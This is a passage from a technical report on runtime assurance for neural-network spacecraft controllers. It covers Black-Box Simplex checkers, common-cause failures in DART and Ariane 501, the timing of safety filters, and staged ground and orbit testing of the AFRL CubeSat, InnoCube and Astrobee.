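All these methods verify the fallback before flight. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes that requirement. The fallback can be any planner, including a neural network, and it can make mistakes. A trusted checker examines each plan in flight and keeps the last one that passed, as in an implicit monitor with an untrusted planner.

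In a docking approach, for example, the learned controller would propose a thrust command at each control step. The planner then builds a candidate plan that starts with this command and continues with a retreat. The checker simulates the candidate and accepts it only if the vehicle would stay within its limits throughout the plan and indefinitely afterwards, with the last command repeating. If the checker accepts the candidate, it replaces the stored plan. Otherwise, the old plan stays. The vehicle then executes the first command of the stored plan and deletes that command from the plan. If the planner crashes or the check takes too long, the vehicle continues with the old plan.

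The safety proof is a short induction. Suppose the stored plan is safe from the current state. The checker accepts only safe candidates, so the stored plan is still safe whether or not a candidate replaces it. After the vehicle executes one command, the rest of the plan is safe from the new state because it was part of a safe plan. So if the mission starts with a safe plan, it always has one, whatever the two untrusted controllers do.

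A checker that rejected everything would also satisfy the first theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second, which they call transparency. It guarantees that the primary controller stays in control throughout if each of its commands leaves some safe plan available, the planner always finds one, and the checker recognises every safe plan. Real planners miss some safe plans and real checkers reject some, and each such failure causes an unnecessary switch to the fallback.

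#### The case studies

One case study simulates robots that start around a circle and cross to the opposite side. Both controllers solve an optimisation problem, and the team stopped the calculations early to produce bad plans. With 12 robots, the checker rejected the proposed plan ten times. All 12 robots still arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, just above the minimum allowed distance of 1.7. In a separate test with seven robots, the team added errors in position and velocity of up to 0.1 units and replaced the simulation with reachability analysis. The check took about 1.5 milliseconds on a laptop, or about 2 milliseconds with continuing disturbances. The 12-robot run had no such errors, and its margin of 0.024 units would have been too small to allow for them.

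The other case study uses simulated F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle. The planner is a set of neural networks that compress an aircraft collision-avoidance system and were designed for two aircraft at a time. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass 175 feet apart. The checker required a separation of 1,500 feet, and the minimum separation with it was 1,602 feet. With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the checker allowed much straighter paths. With 15 aircraft and 240 state variables, the minimum separation was 1,500.5 feet.

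The results are good evidence that two unreliable controllers can produce safe behaviour when the checker's model is exact. The margin was only half a foot, so safety depends heavily on the model being exact. Computing time is also a concern, because the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, and simulating 15 aircraft one after another would run less than four times faster than real time. At that speed, the checker could look ahead about seven seconds in the two seconds between decisions. Docking involves fewer vehicles and simpler equations, but flight computers are much slower than laptops.

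#### What it still assumes

The stored plan keeps the vehicle safe only if the checker is correct, its model includes the worst disturbance, and the actuators carry out the plan. If a thruster fails, the stored plan may no longer work, and the planner may not find a replacement from the vehicle's current state. A conventional fallback is also vulnerable to thruster failure, but the team can at least prove in advance that it works with one thruster out.

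The stored plan is also a fixed list of commands, with no corrections for errors along the way. In the robot study, uncertainty about velocity made the predicted region grow with every step, so a longer retreat needs more room.

Permanent safety is the hardest requirement to meet in orbit. A ground robot can end its plan by stopping. The natural way for a spacecraft to end is on an ellipse with its thrusters off, but a checker that allowed for a speed error of 1 centimetre per second would have to reject the flat ellipse. It could accept the tilted one if it allowed only for the initial error. However, no unpowered orbit is safe forever against a disturbance that can push in any direction indefinitely. The team would have to either accept a plan that is safe for a stated number of hours or end the plan with a feedback controller that corrects the drift. Mehmood and colleagues suggest the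 second option, using a controller that is stable near its target. The team would have to verify that controller beforehand, but over a much smaller region than a complete fallback would need.

### Whether a standard could accept it

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) restates the classical rule that the safe controller may do much less than the advanced one but must be simple and verified. By that definition, the planner in Black-Box Simplex is not a safe controller. An applicant who labelled it the fallback under F3269 would have to develop it to the assurance level of the function it protects. If the planner is a neural network or a large optimiser, this brings back the certification problem that runtime assurance was meant to avoid.

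It would be better to declare the planner a second unassured function, alongside the learned controller. The fallback is then the stored plan and its playback software, and the checker serves as the monitor. The playback software is trivial to verify. The applicant would still have to persuade the authority on coverage, because coverage depends on which plan is stored and can't be mapped before the flight. The induction proof is a reasonable substitute for that map, since it shows that the vehicle never enters a state without a valid plan while the assumptions hold.

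Brat and Pai's recommendations are harder to meet. A checker that performs reachability analysis is a substantial program and may not be as simple as they recommend, though engineers can at least specify exactly what counts as correct. If their "viable" states include the one just after a thruster failure, a plan that assumes healthy thrusters does not meet the recommendations.

An authority could therefore reasonably accept the design provided every stored plan ends with the spacecraft under the control of a small fallback controller that was verified before flight, and with enough propellant and power to remain under that control for a stated time. The checker would need to meet the full assurance level, while the planner would not need to meet any. The authority should also ask for plans that remain safe if any one thruster fails, which the checker can test by simulating each failure in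 turn.

Checking fallback plans in flight is more than a straight docking approach needs, because one abort burn to a tilted ellipse may work from every permitted state, and a team can verify that burn on the ground. In-flight checking is more useful for inspecting a large client with protruding panels, where the safe escape route changes from minute to minute.

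## Keeping the protection independent of the learned controller's failures

A proof that a fallback works assumes a reasonably accurate position estimate, a working computer and responsive thrusters. The learned controller usually depends on the same estimate, computer and thrusters. If one of them fails, the network may steer the spacecraft towards the client while a correctly written monitor detects nothing wrong or a proven fallback sends commands that never reach a valve. This is a common-cause failure. In the earlier risk calculation, a shared fault behind only 2% of the unsafe commands put the risk at twenty times the target.

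Official inquiries have documented in detail two vehicle failures in which one fault disabled both a function and its protection. Neither vehicle had a learned controller.

### DART and the shared navigation estimate

NASA launched DART, the Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology, on 15 April 2005. The spacecraft was meant to approach an older satellite, MUBLCOM, without help from the ground, but collided with it less than 11 hours after launch. NASA did not publish the full inquiry report because of export rules, but its *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* describes the causes.

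DART's navigation software estimated position and velocity and compared the estimate with GPS measurements. When the two differed too much, the software discarded the estimate and restarted from the primary GPS receiver, whose velocity was wrong by about 0.6 metres per second. The new estimate diverged too, and the software restarted about every three minutes throughout the mission. The errors caused needless thruster firings that used up propellant. The receiver's velocity error was a known bug that the team had never fixed, and the simulated receiver in the preflight tests measured velocity perfectly.

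DART also had a close-range laser sensor that would start measuring distance only after the spacecraft had flown through an imaginary sphere, 6.3 metres in radius and 200 metres behind MUBLCOM. DART missed the sphere by less than 2 metres, so the sensor kept supplying only the direction to MUBLCOM. DART steered accurately towards the satellite but could not measure how far away it was.

DART's collision avoidance software used the same navigation data as its guidance. At impact, DART was closing at 1.5 metres per second, but its navigation system showed it 130 metres away and retreating at 0.3 metres per second. Even a perfect stopping-distance monitor would not have intervened on that data, because a retreating vehicle needs no room to stop. The collision avoidance software activated 1 minute and 23 seconds before impact, but it could not act effectively with a false position and speed.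 If DART was closing at 1.5 metres per second throughout, it was then about 125 metres away, and a steady deceleration of 0.009 metres per second squared would have stopped it in time.

A fallback should therefore depend as little as possible on the shared estimate. DART's measurement of the direction to MUBLCOM was good and improving, so a fallback that fired thrusters for a fixed time to move away from MUBLCOM would have needed neither range nor speed. The software could also have counted its own resets, roughly 200 before the collision, and retreated early because of them. Ground staff noticed the navigation anomalies hours before the collision, but DART could not receive commands.

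NASA recommended that future vehicles of this kind have a collision avoidance sensor completely independent of the primary navigation sensors. It also found that DART's failure analysis had covered the total loss of navigation components but not degraded performance. A monitor can detect a dead sensor fairly easily, but a sensor that is wrong by 0.6 metres per second appears to be working normally.

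### Ariane 501 and the identical backup

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about 39 seconds after the start of its ignition sequence. It had two inertial reference units, which measure orientation and motion, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) found that both units tried to convert a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The number was too large, and each unit shut down, as its specification required after any software error.

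The standby unit failed first and the active one about 0.05 seconds later, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. It read the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees from its direction of travel, and aerodynamic forces broke it apart.

The faulty code aligned the units before launch and did nothing useful after lift-off. Engineers had reused it from Ariane 4, where it worked because horizontal velocity built up only a fifth as fast. Nobody had put Ariane 5's trajectory in the units' specification, and the full-system simulations used software models instead of the real units.

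Shutting down a faulty unit makes sense after a random hardware failure, because the other unit is probably healthy, but after a software error the other unit probably has the same problem. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board criticised a culture that addressed only random hardware failures, and argued that engineers should assume software is faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct.

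A fallback should not be a copy of the primary controller, and it should also suit the conditions it will operate in. The Ariane 4 software had a good flight record but failed because a new vehicle took it outside the conditions it was written for. A learned controller could likewise take a trusted fallback outside its intended conditions by approaching faster, or from a more unusual angle, than any earlier controller did. Brat and Pai recommend verifying that the operating conditions assumed for the fallback match those it will meet.

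One protective system on the rocket, the destruct system, did work. It responded when the links between the boosters and the main stage broke, and it needed no data from the inertial units.

### What the network and its protection share

#### Navigation and sensors

The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) notes that traditional monitors often assume the state estimate is reliable. That assumption is especially risky if another neural network produces the estimate from camera images. Designers normally forbid a monitor to use a neural network's outputs, although Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, derive conditions under which it can do so safely. A simple rule for docking would be to let the learned estimate make the monitor trigger earlier but never later.

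InnoCube shows that the protection can share the learned controller's attitude estimate when the fallback doesn't need it. In InnoCube's experiments, that estimate came only from gyroscopes, by adding up measured rotation over time. Djebko and colleagues found and corrected a gyroscope bias of 0.76 degrees per second on one axis. Without that correction, the estimate would have drifted by 87 degrees during the 114-second first manoeuvre, and a pointing monitor using the same estimate would have missed the drift. But InnoCube's fallback just turns the learned controller off, which requires no knowledge of attitude, whereas a docking vehicle needs to know its attitude to retreat.

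#### Actuators and power

The fallback nearly always uses the same thrusters or wheels as the network. If a thruster valve sticks open, no command from either controller will close it, so the vehicle needs a second shut-off valve upstream. A network can also disable the fallback without any hardware failing, for example by leaving the reaction wheels too close to their maximum speed to turn the satellite any further. A monitor on wheel speed prevents this if it reserves enough capacity for the fallback.

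The processor running the neural network may draw a sudden surge of current, which can lower the supply voltage and restart every computer on the same power line. A current limiter on that processor's supply is an inexpensive way to guard against this.

#### Memory and clock

Radiation can flip a single bit in memory. Suppose a monitor stores a speed limit of 0.2 metres per second as a standard 32-bit number. If the highest bit of the exponent flips, the limit becomes about 7 × 10³⁷ metres per second, and the monitor will never trigger. A bug in the network's software could also overwrite the limit. Keeping three copies of each limit and using the majority value takes very little memory.

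A stopped clock can freeze both controllers while a thruster is firing. A subtler timing fault makes old data look new. At a closing speed of 0.2 metres per second, a ten-second-old range reading puts the client 2 metres further away than it is. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* lists the age of an observation among the things to check before acting on a command.

#### The simulator and the people

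If a team trains the network, tunes the monitor and tests the fallback in one simulator, the tests may all miss an error in the simulator's thruster model. The satellite experiment by Hobbs and colleagues included a "watchdog", a statistical model that uses the network's internal values to predict poor performance. It worked well in orbit, where its prediction began to fall nearly six minutes before the satellite stopped meeting its pointing requirement. But the team had fitted it to simulation data, so an error in the simulator could have caused errors in both the network and the watchdog.

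A second development team helps only if it also questions the requirements. Most of DART's team did not know that the navigation software used the GPS velocity, so nobody thought to model the error. Ariane's supplier followed its specification, and a second supplier with the same specification might well have made the same mistake. An outside group is more useful doing its own hazard analysis than writing a second version of the code.

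### Countermeasures and the evidence for them

Small satellites rarely have the power or space to duplicate everything. The costs below are rough judgements for a satellite of InnoCube's size or somewhat larger.

| Countermeasure | Cost on a small satellite | What it misses | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate range sensor of a different type | High: mass, power and a clear view of the client | Conditions that blind both sensors | Errors of both sensors in the same lighting, and tests with plausible false readings |
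| Consistency checks | Low: mainly software | Errors that grow slowly | Smallest error detected, time to detect it, and false alarm rate |
| Partitioned software | Moderate: a suitable operating system and spare processing time | Processor and operating system faults | Tests in which the network's program crashes, overruns and writes outside its memory |
| Separate processor for the protection | Moderate: another board and its wiring | Shared sensors, power and requirements | A test with the network's computer switched off at the worst moment |
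| Hardware watchdog timer | Very low: one small component | Software that runs but gives wrong answers | Measured time from a freeze to the fallback's first thrust |
| Radiation protection | Low for error-correcting memory, high for a hardened processor | Design errors | Radiation tests of the same parts, and expected error rates in the planned orbit |

Consistency checks give the most protection for the effort. DART's velocity error added up to 36 metres over one minute, so comparing the receiver's velocity with the change in its position would probably have exposed the fault. Aircraft GPS receivers use a related check, which tests whether the measured distances to several satellites agree. Brat and Pai describe it as a form of runtime assurance. ASTM's input manager would make such checks. They can miss a slowly growing bias, so a close approach also needs a second sensor. When the two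 sensors disagree, the monitor should use the shorter distance and the higher closing speed, although this causes more false alarms.

Partitioning gives each program its own memory and fixed time slots, which the operating system enforces. InnoCube's monitor runs in a separate module of the attitude control software. This makes the code easier to review, but the module is a partition only if something stops other modules from interfering with it. InnoCube also has a spare control board, but it stays off until needed, so it cannot monitor the first one.

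A separate processor gives stronger isolation. On OPS-SAT, an ESA satellite that ran software experiments until 2024, the main spacecraft systems monitored the experimental computer and could take back control at any time, according to *Compressing Onboard Language Models for Space Robots under a Behavioral-Fidelity Requirement* (2026). The Perseverance Mars rover pairs a radiation-hardened main computer with a faster commercial chip. The same division suits a learned controller, with the network on the commercial chip and the monitor, switch and fallback on the hardened computer. Protection simple enough to run on a microcontroller may need less than a watt.

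A hardware watchdog timer restarts a computer that stops sending a regular signal. The monitor's code should send the signal after each completed check, because an unrelated routine could keep sending it while the monitor was stuck. The timer also needs its own clock. The vehicle coasts while the computer restarts, so at a closing speed of 0.2 metres per second, a 30-second restart brings it 6 metres closer to its target. A watchdog timer would not have saved DART, because DART's software was running the whole time.

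The assessor should first ask for a list of everything that both the network and the protection use, including what happens if each item is lost or slightly wrong. Brat and Pai similarly recommend identifying and managing these dependencies. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) also recommends testing safeguards together as well as individually, because one shared failure can compromise several of them.

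### How long a safe command takes

A shared processor also creates a timing problem, because a correct command that arrives late may no longer be safe. *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) measures how long neural networks and safety filters take to run for a simulated inspection spacecraft. The tests used three commercial Nvidia boards (the Jetson AGX Orin, AGX Xavier and Orin Nano) and one radiation-tolerant computer, the Unibap iX10. The networks had two hidden layers of 256 units, and the filters enforced six limits on position and speed.

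They compared an explicit filter, an implicit filter that simulated the fallback 20 seconds ahead, and a discrete filter. The discrete filter predicted the state at the next time step, which usually required a slower, nonlinear solver. In the table, "typical" means the average of the middle half of the measurements, in milliseconds.

| Configuration | Commercial, typical | Commercial, longest | Radiation-tolerant, typical | Radiation-tolerant, longest |
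|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.8–1.3 | 5.3 | 0.02–0.03 | 0.16 |
| Network and explicit filter | 2.4–4.6 | 15.0 | 0.14–0.15 | 2.0 |
| Network and implicit filter, 1-second steps | 13.3–20.2 | 45.2 | 5.2–5.6 | 9.8 |
| Network and discrete filter | 9.1–15.3 | 1,925 | 3.7–12.8 | 60,000 |

The study's main result, a safe command in under 20 milliseconds, applies to the explicit filter. The radiation-tolerant iX10 ran C++ code while the commercial boards ran Python, so its better times do not mean that radiation-tolerant hardware is faster.

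A filter that is fast on average can still be dangerously slow on some runs. In one test of the discrete filter on the iX10, the typical run took 8.8 milliseconds, but the longest reached the 60-second cut-off. A spacecraft closing at 0.2 metres per second travels 12 metres in 60 seconds, which is more than the 11.5-metre handover distance in the earlier docking example.

The learned controller can also affect how long its protection takes to run. When the discrete filter on the iX10 followed a network with eleven inputs, its longest time was 62 milliseconds. With a six-input network, several runs reached the 60-second cut-off. A team that retrains its network should therefore repeat the timing tests, even if the filter's code has not changed.

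Dunlap and colleagues estimate that the inspection task needs at most ten commands a second, or 100 milliseconds each, and conclude that every configuration except the discrete filter can meet this. But their tables show that, with random commands in place of a network's, the explicit filter once took 148 milliseconds on the Orin Nano and the implicit filter once took 543 on the AGX Xavier. Random commands are a fair test because the filter matters most when the network performs badly. The 543-millisecond figure may be a recording error, since its whole row closely resembles the discrete filter's results.

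The filter's longest observed run time is also not a proven maximum. If 10,000 runs include no overrun, the 95% upper bound on the overrun rate is about 3 in 10,000. A one-hour approach with ten commands a second has 36,000 steps, so a rate at that bound would mean about 11 overruns. A team needs either an analysis of the longest possible path through the code or a hard deadline after which the switch bypasses the filter and uses the fallback.

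Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering*, show how computing time reduces the safety margin. Their filter requires

$$(a+b)\,T+\kappa<\delta<\delta_{\text{feas}}$$

where T is the longest computing time, a and b are the fastest rates at which the margin can shrink under the old and new commands, and κ is a reserve for triggering the calculation. The filter demands an extra margin δ from every command, and δ_feas is the most that the thrusters can provide from every safe state. If T is too long, no suitable δ exists, however good the average time is. In a simulated spacecraft approach, their method kept the vehicle safe with fewer solver calls than a filter running at fixed intervals. It assumes a known limit on computing time and exact knowledge of the spacecraft's state, so it would not have helped DART.

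Later measurements add little. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* summarises the same tests and gives longest times well below 2 milliseconds for most configurations on both kinds of processor, but these figures do not match the 2024 tables. After processor tests, Hobbs and colleagues sent commands less often, but only because the satellite needed time to settle between manoeuvres. InnoCube ran its network and monitor once a second in orbit on a 40-megahertz microcontroller, but its worst-case times are unpublished.

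Dunlap and colleagues left radiation-hardened processors to future work, and nobody seems to have published comparable results for them since. The iX10 runs at up to 3.6 gigahertz, 90 times InnoCube's clock rate. If run time depended only on clock rate, the network and explicit filter, which took up to 2 milliseconds on the iX10, would take up to 180 milliseconds on InnoCube's microcontroller. That would fit a control loop that runs once a second but not one that runs ten times a second. The actual time would probably be longer, because the iX10 does more work in each clock cycle.

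## Testing the protected controller on the ground and in orbit

Engineers cannot use a simulator on a desktop computer to learn a protected controller's run time, whether a wheel turns when the software commands it, whether each command reaches the next program in the format that program requires, or how often noisy measurements trigger the monitor. They find out by replacing simulated parts with real ones, a few at a time, until they are testing the complete vehicle in orbit.

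### The test sequence

In their October 2026 framework, Hobbs and colleagues divide this testing into six stages, which correspond loosely to the readiness levels that space agencies use to grade new technology. They also describe a learned attitude controller that went through all but one of the stages and then flew on a 6U CubeSat.

| Stage | What is real | Typical problems it exposes | The CubeSat controller |
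|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | Nothing; the simulator uses textbook equations of motion | Poor training, rare combinations of conditions | Thousands of tests |
| Detailed simulation | Nothing, but engineers check the model against spacecraft data | Actuators at their limits, clashes between subsystems | Run in Basilisk, an open-source simulator |
| Flight processor in the loop | The computer | Timing, interfaces between programs | Ten tests |
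| Flight hardware in the loop | The computer, control board and reaction wheels | Unexpected responses from the hardware | Eight tests |
| Physical emulation | The motion of a stand-in vehicle | Sensor errors, contact between vehicles | Skipped |
| Flight | Everything | Errors in all the earlier models | Flown |

"In the loop" means that the simulator responds to the network's output. In the processor tests, the simulator sent the satellite's state to the flight processor, where the network produced an attitude waypoint. The simulator then calculated how the satellite would move and sent the next state. The hardware tests added a duplicate of the satellite's attitude control board, which interpreted each command and drove real reaction wheels.

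The team ran some of the simple simulations with random conditions and others with adaptive stress testing, in which a search algorithm looks for conditions that make the controller fail. This finds rare failures much faster than random sampling. However, the results don't give a failure rate, because the algorithm picks conditions for their difficulty, not their likelihood.

The handful of tests on the flight processor showed that the satellite needed more time to settle between commands. They also exposed an error in the waypoint calculation that thousands of simple simulations had not revealed, probably because the simulator bypassed some of the code that turns the network's output into a command for the satellite. If so, more runs of the same simulator would never have exposed the error.

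Ten processor tests and eight hardware tests are enough to catch mistakes that happen every time, but far too few to measure how often the controller fails. Each correction also restarts the count. If the sixth of ten tests exposes an error and the team fixes it, only the last four test the corrected software.

The framework can also inject faults, such as a failed wheel or sensor, into the hardware tests, but the team had not yet done this. A team testing runtime assurance should prioritize fault injection, because the protection matters most when something has failed.

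In physical emulation, a robot arm, a drone or a vehicle on an air bearing usually copies the spacecraft's motion on a smaller scale. If 1,000 metres in orbit become one metre in the laboratory, a centimetre of wobble represents ten metres of error, which makes the test severe for the controller. The team skipped this stage mainly because its network did not use cameras or other new sensors. For future missions, Hobbs and colleagues recommend a shorter sequence of simple simulation, a few processor tests, and hardware tests of the riskiest cases. That sequence is reasonable for pointing a CubeSat, but a docking team would still need emulation to test how its sensors perform at close range and what happens when two vehicles touch.

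### The CubeSat flight

On this flight, the network could not always meet both its 30-degree pointing limit and its 45-degree Sun limit. The two conflict whenever the Sun is less than 15 degrees from the assigned direction. The network broke the pointing limit at about 1,250 seconds but never broke the Sun limit.

After the flight, the team reran its ground tests from the satellite's actual starting state and compared the results with the telemetry. The attitudes typically agreed to within 5 degrees, with the largest differences while the satellite was settling after a large turn. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that ground tests can accurately predict behaviour in orbit. But the comparison used information that nobody had before launch, and they acknowledge that exact prediction is nearly impossible without it. A stronger test would record the expected range of every important quantity before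 the flight, then count how often the telemetry falls outside it.

A 5-degree disagreement is harmless for a 30-degree pointing limit, but it matters for the Sun limit, because a ground test that met that limit by 3 degrees would not show that the flight is safe.

#### The watchdog

The satellite's watchdog, BetterNet, uses the network's internal values to predict whether the satellite will meet both pointing requirements. It also produces an outlier score, which rises when the situation is unlike the simulations used to fit the watchdog. When the score is high, the prediction should be trusted less.

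The predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, about 350 seconds before the sensor stopped meeting its pointing requirement. That much warning would be very useful to a monitor that has to start a slow retreat. The outlier score stayed low throughout.

But a much simpler program could have given the same warning. In a typical low orbit, the Sun's direction moves up to about 22 degrees in 350 seconds relative to a frame that turns with the orbit. The satellite's orbit and the Sun's position are predictable, so an engineer could have calculated the conflict hours in advance. A better test of the watchdog would be a failure caused by the network itself, such as a bad command in an ordinary situation.

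A team also can't estimate the false alarm rate from one correct warning, and that rate matters a lot when failures are rare. Suppose a watchdog warns before 90% of failures but also raises an alarm on 5% of good runs. If the network fails on one run in 100, 1,000 runs produce 9 correct warnings and about 50 false ones, so roughly 85% of the warnings are false. A team could still use such a watchdog to alert operators or request another measurement, but retreating after every warning would waste a lot of propellant.

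#### Shadow mode

AFRL's announcement of 28 July 2026 appears to describe the same flight, although it does not name the paper. AFRL uploaded a network to a CubeSat, and the network controlled the satellite's orientation within a single orbit without human intervention. According to the announcement, the watchdog and the "guardrails", AFRL's term for runtime assurance, ran in shadow mode, which means they processed live data and recorded how they would have responded but could not change any commands.

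The flight is good evidence that a network can choose sensible waypoints in orbit. But Hobbs and colleagues leave the guardrails' results to a later paper, so the flight has not yet provided public evidence on whether the protection would have intervened, or whether it would have been right to.

Shadow mode is a sensible first step because a false alarm does no harm. It shows how often real sensor noise would trigger the monitor and how long each check takes in flight. If the monitor would not have triggered during any of 100 ordinary manoeuvres, the false alarm rate is probably below 3%.

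Shadow testing is much less informative about missed detections, because most flights contain no danger to detect. The team can test for them by feeding the shadow monitor false data while the vehicle flies on true data. For example, the team could subtract 20 metres from the measured distance to the client and check that the monitor responds in time.

In shadow mode, the fallback never fires a thruster, so the test cannot reveal a disconnected valve or a jolt when control switches between the network and the fallback. The test also cannot show what would happen after the first recorded intervention, because the vehicle stays on the network's path instead of following the fallback's. If the log shows 30 interventions on one approach, the fallback might have intervened only once under live protection, or 50 times. Engineers have to simulate the fallback from the first recorded intervention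 to find out.

### Flights and experiments with live protection

Hardly anyone has tested a learned spacecraft controller outside a simulator. Lu and colleagues sorted 203 papers by the most direct kind of test in each, and 189 rely on simulation alone. Five connected spacecraft hardware to a simulator, four used a physical testbed, and two tested flight processors or software. Only three report a network in control in orbit, on two flights, InnoCube and Astrobee.

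That count leaves out the AFRL satellite and an August 2026 flight by Shield AI, a defence company, and Sedaro, which makes spacecraft simulation software. Anyone citing the Shield AI flight as a precedent should first check what its software could command and whether any protection was active, because reports of "AI control" can cover very different things. For example, a project on ESA's OPS-SAT set out to have a network adjust a conventional attitude controller, but the flight tests covered only the software interfaces and some preset wheel commands, and the network never controlled the satellite.

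| Test | What the network commanded | Protection | Did it act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFRL CubeSat, 2026 | Attitude waypoints | Guardrails in shadow mode | It could not |
| InnoCube, from October 2025 | Torque of three reaction wheels | Limits on the wheels, and a switch to an idle state | The switch never triggered |
| Astrobee, May 2025 | Force and torque | Switch to the standard controller | Yes, once |
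| Drones imitating spacecraft, 2024 | Thrust in three directions | Safety filter, plus the laboratory's own protection | Yes, both |

#### InnoCube

InnoCube's network directly controlled the wheels, within limits. Djebko and colleagues trained it in two rounds. In the first, they rewarded the network most when the satellite was nearly still and within about one degree of its target, and penalized it for turning away. This version made the first flight, on 30 October 2025, under wheel limits that the operators had tightened after its training. The team then trained it for another billion time steps with the new limits in the simulator, and added penalties for jerky commands and for turning faster than 10 degrees per second. The retrained network flew in December.

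The team called its protection the Safety Cage, after a design in the ECSS machine learning handbook. A failure analysis had identified fast spinning as the main danger, because it could strain the flexible antennas and weaken the radio link. The cage therefore capped the torque and speed of each wheel. A separate module checked the telemetry against limits, including a maximum rotation rate of 20 degrees per second. If the satellite exceeded any limit, the software would disable the network, stop sending commands to the actuators, and later turn off the wheels. Only the operators could then restart the experiment.

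This idle state is a sound fallback for InnoCube because the satellite has solar panels on all four long sides and gains energy even while tumbling. The operators also limited each unattended experiment to 15 minutes, for safety and to save power.

The cap on wheel speed does part of the monitor's work. When a wheel speeds up, the satellite turns the other way at a rate

$$\omega=\frac{I_w}{I}\,\Omega$$

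where Ω is the wheel's speed, I_w its moment of inertia and I the satellite's. If everything starts at rest, a cap of 1,500 revolutions per minute keeps rotation about either of the short axes to about 12 degrees per second. About the long axis, where the satellite is easier to spin, the original cap of 500 revolutions per minute allowed 17 degrees per second. The operators later raised it to 700, which allows 24. From then on, the wheel cap alone could not enforce the 20-degree limit on that axis, and the separate check on rotation rate became necessary. Operators can change the cage's limits by radio, so a similar change could weaken the protection without anyone noticing. It would be wise to repeat this calculation before every change.

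The Safety Cage never triggered during any experiment. This is an encouraging sign for the network and shows that the cage does not constantly raise false alarms. But it does not show whether the monitor would have caught a real fault, and the flight never tested the automatic switch to the idle state.

#### Seven successes out of seven

On 17 December 2025, InnoCube's network performed seven manoeuvres in one 15-minute session. Each time it brought the satellite to within one degree of the target on every axis and held it there for at least 15 seconds. The satellite's conventional controller had done the same on three of seven attempts two days earlier.

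The calculation used earlier for the reliability of flight safety systems gives the 95% upper bound on the failure probability p:

$$(1-p)^7=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/7}\approx 0.35$$

A network that fails on about a third of its manoeuvres could therefore produce this record by chance. Djebko and colleagues also report six manoeuvres from varied starting orientations, all successful. Pooling the two sets gives 13 successes and lowers the upper bound on the failure rate to about 21%. This bound still assumes that the manoeuvres are independent, but one satellite performed all of them within a few days, using the same three wheels.

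The comparison with the conventional controller has stronger support. The two controllers had ten successes between them, and seven were the network's. If they were equally good, the network would do that well by chance only about 3.5% of the time. The conventional controller also succeeded on two of the six varied manoeuvres. Across both sets, the network's lead would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

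So the network probably settles within one degree more often than the conventional controller did with the team's tuning. But nobody had tried to make the conventional controller precise, because the satellite's most demanding task needed an accuracy of only 17 degrees. The conventional controller reached every target in the first set once the team relaxed the threshold to 1.8 degrees. The success measure also relies on the satellite's gyroscopes, so any drift in them would affect the true pointing without affecting the score. For an approver, it matters more that no manoeuvre broke a safety limit, because failing to settle within one degree is not a safety failure. The same weak bound applies to that safety result.

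InnoCube would need 299 successful manoeuvres in a row to bring the bound down to 1%. That would take 43 sessions, which a pointing satellite could complete in about six weeks if its operators allowed one a day. A docking vehicle can't repeat its manoeuvre that often, because every approach uses propellant and brings it close to another spacecraft. Its team will have to get most of their numbers from simulation and use a few flights to check the simulator.

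By that standard, InnoCube's simulator did only moderately well. It predicted that the seven manoeuvres would take an average of 34 seconds to settle, but they took 66 in orbit. The final accuracy was similar in simulation and in orbit. The simulator underestimated the settling time partly because it omitted two behaviours of the real wheels, which can fail to respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after switching on and sometimes stick near zero speed. The delay in wheel response was only an inconvenience in a pointing test, but a docking vehicle closing at 0.2 metres per second would travel 4 metres in the 20 seconds before its wheels responded.

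#### Astrobee

The only reported case of an automatic fallback taking over from a learned controller in space comes from the Astrobee robot. *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY)* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) describes the flight on 27 May 2025, in which a neural network replaced the program that calculates the force and torque needed to move the robot. The existing software still estimated the robot's position and divided the force among its fans. In about seven minutes, the robot undocked, turned both ways, moved half a metre, and tried twice to dock again.

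The first attempt failed. The robot's position error grew beyond the threshold set for the network, and the software switched to Astrobee's standard controller, which held the robot still. An operator then ordered a second attempt, and the robot docked while out of contact with the ground.

Chapin and colleagues could not determine the cause but suspect a fault in the position estimate. If they are right, the fault also affected the fallback, because the standard controller uses the same estimate as the network. Holding still worked for a slow, 30-centimetre cube driven by fans inside a cabin. Outside the station, a vehicle that holds position on a wrong estimate could drift into its client, as DART's collision shows. The monitor was also fairly basic. It checked how far the robot was from its intended position but did not calculate whether the fallback could still recover.

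The one failure in eight manoeuvres in orbit should not have been a surprise. In Stewart and colleagues' simulator, the network that flew reached its goal, to within 10 centimetres and 20 degrees, on about 92% of attempts, so it failed about one time in twelve. Because the flight included only eight manoeuvres, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate in orbit is about 47%.

The team reached 92% by raising the difficulty of training over 22 levels, varying the goal and the robot's mass. They varied the mass because nobody knew whether Astrobee would be carrying equipment during the test. A network trained on the same task without these levels succeeded less than 10% of the time.

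The network also performed worse than the controller it replaced. In simulation, it drifted sideways and ended with a larger error. It drifted again in ground tests, where a copy of the robot floated on air bearings over a granite table. Chapin and colleagues present the flight as a proof of concept, but an approver would want a better reason to accept the extra risk near another spacecraft.

#### Drones that imitate spacecraft

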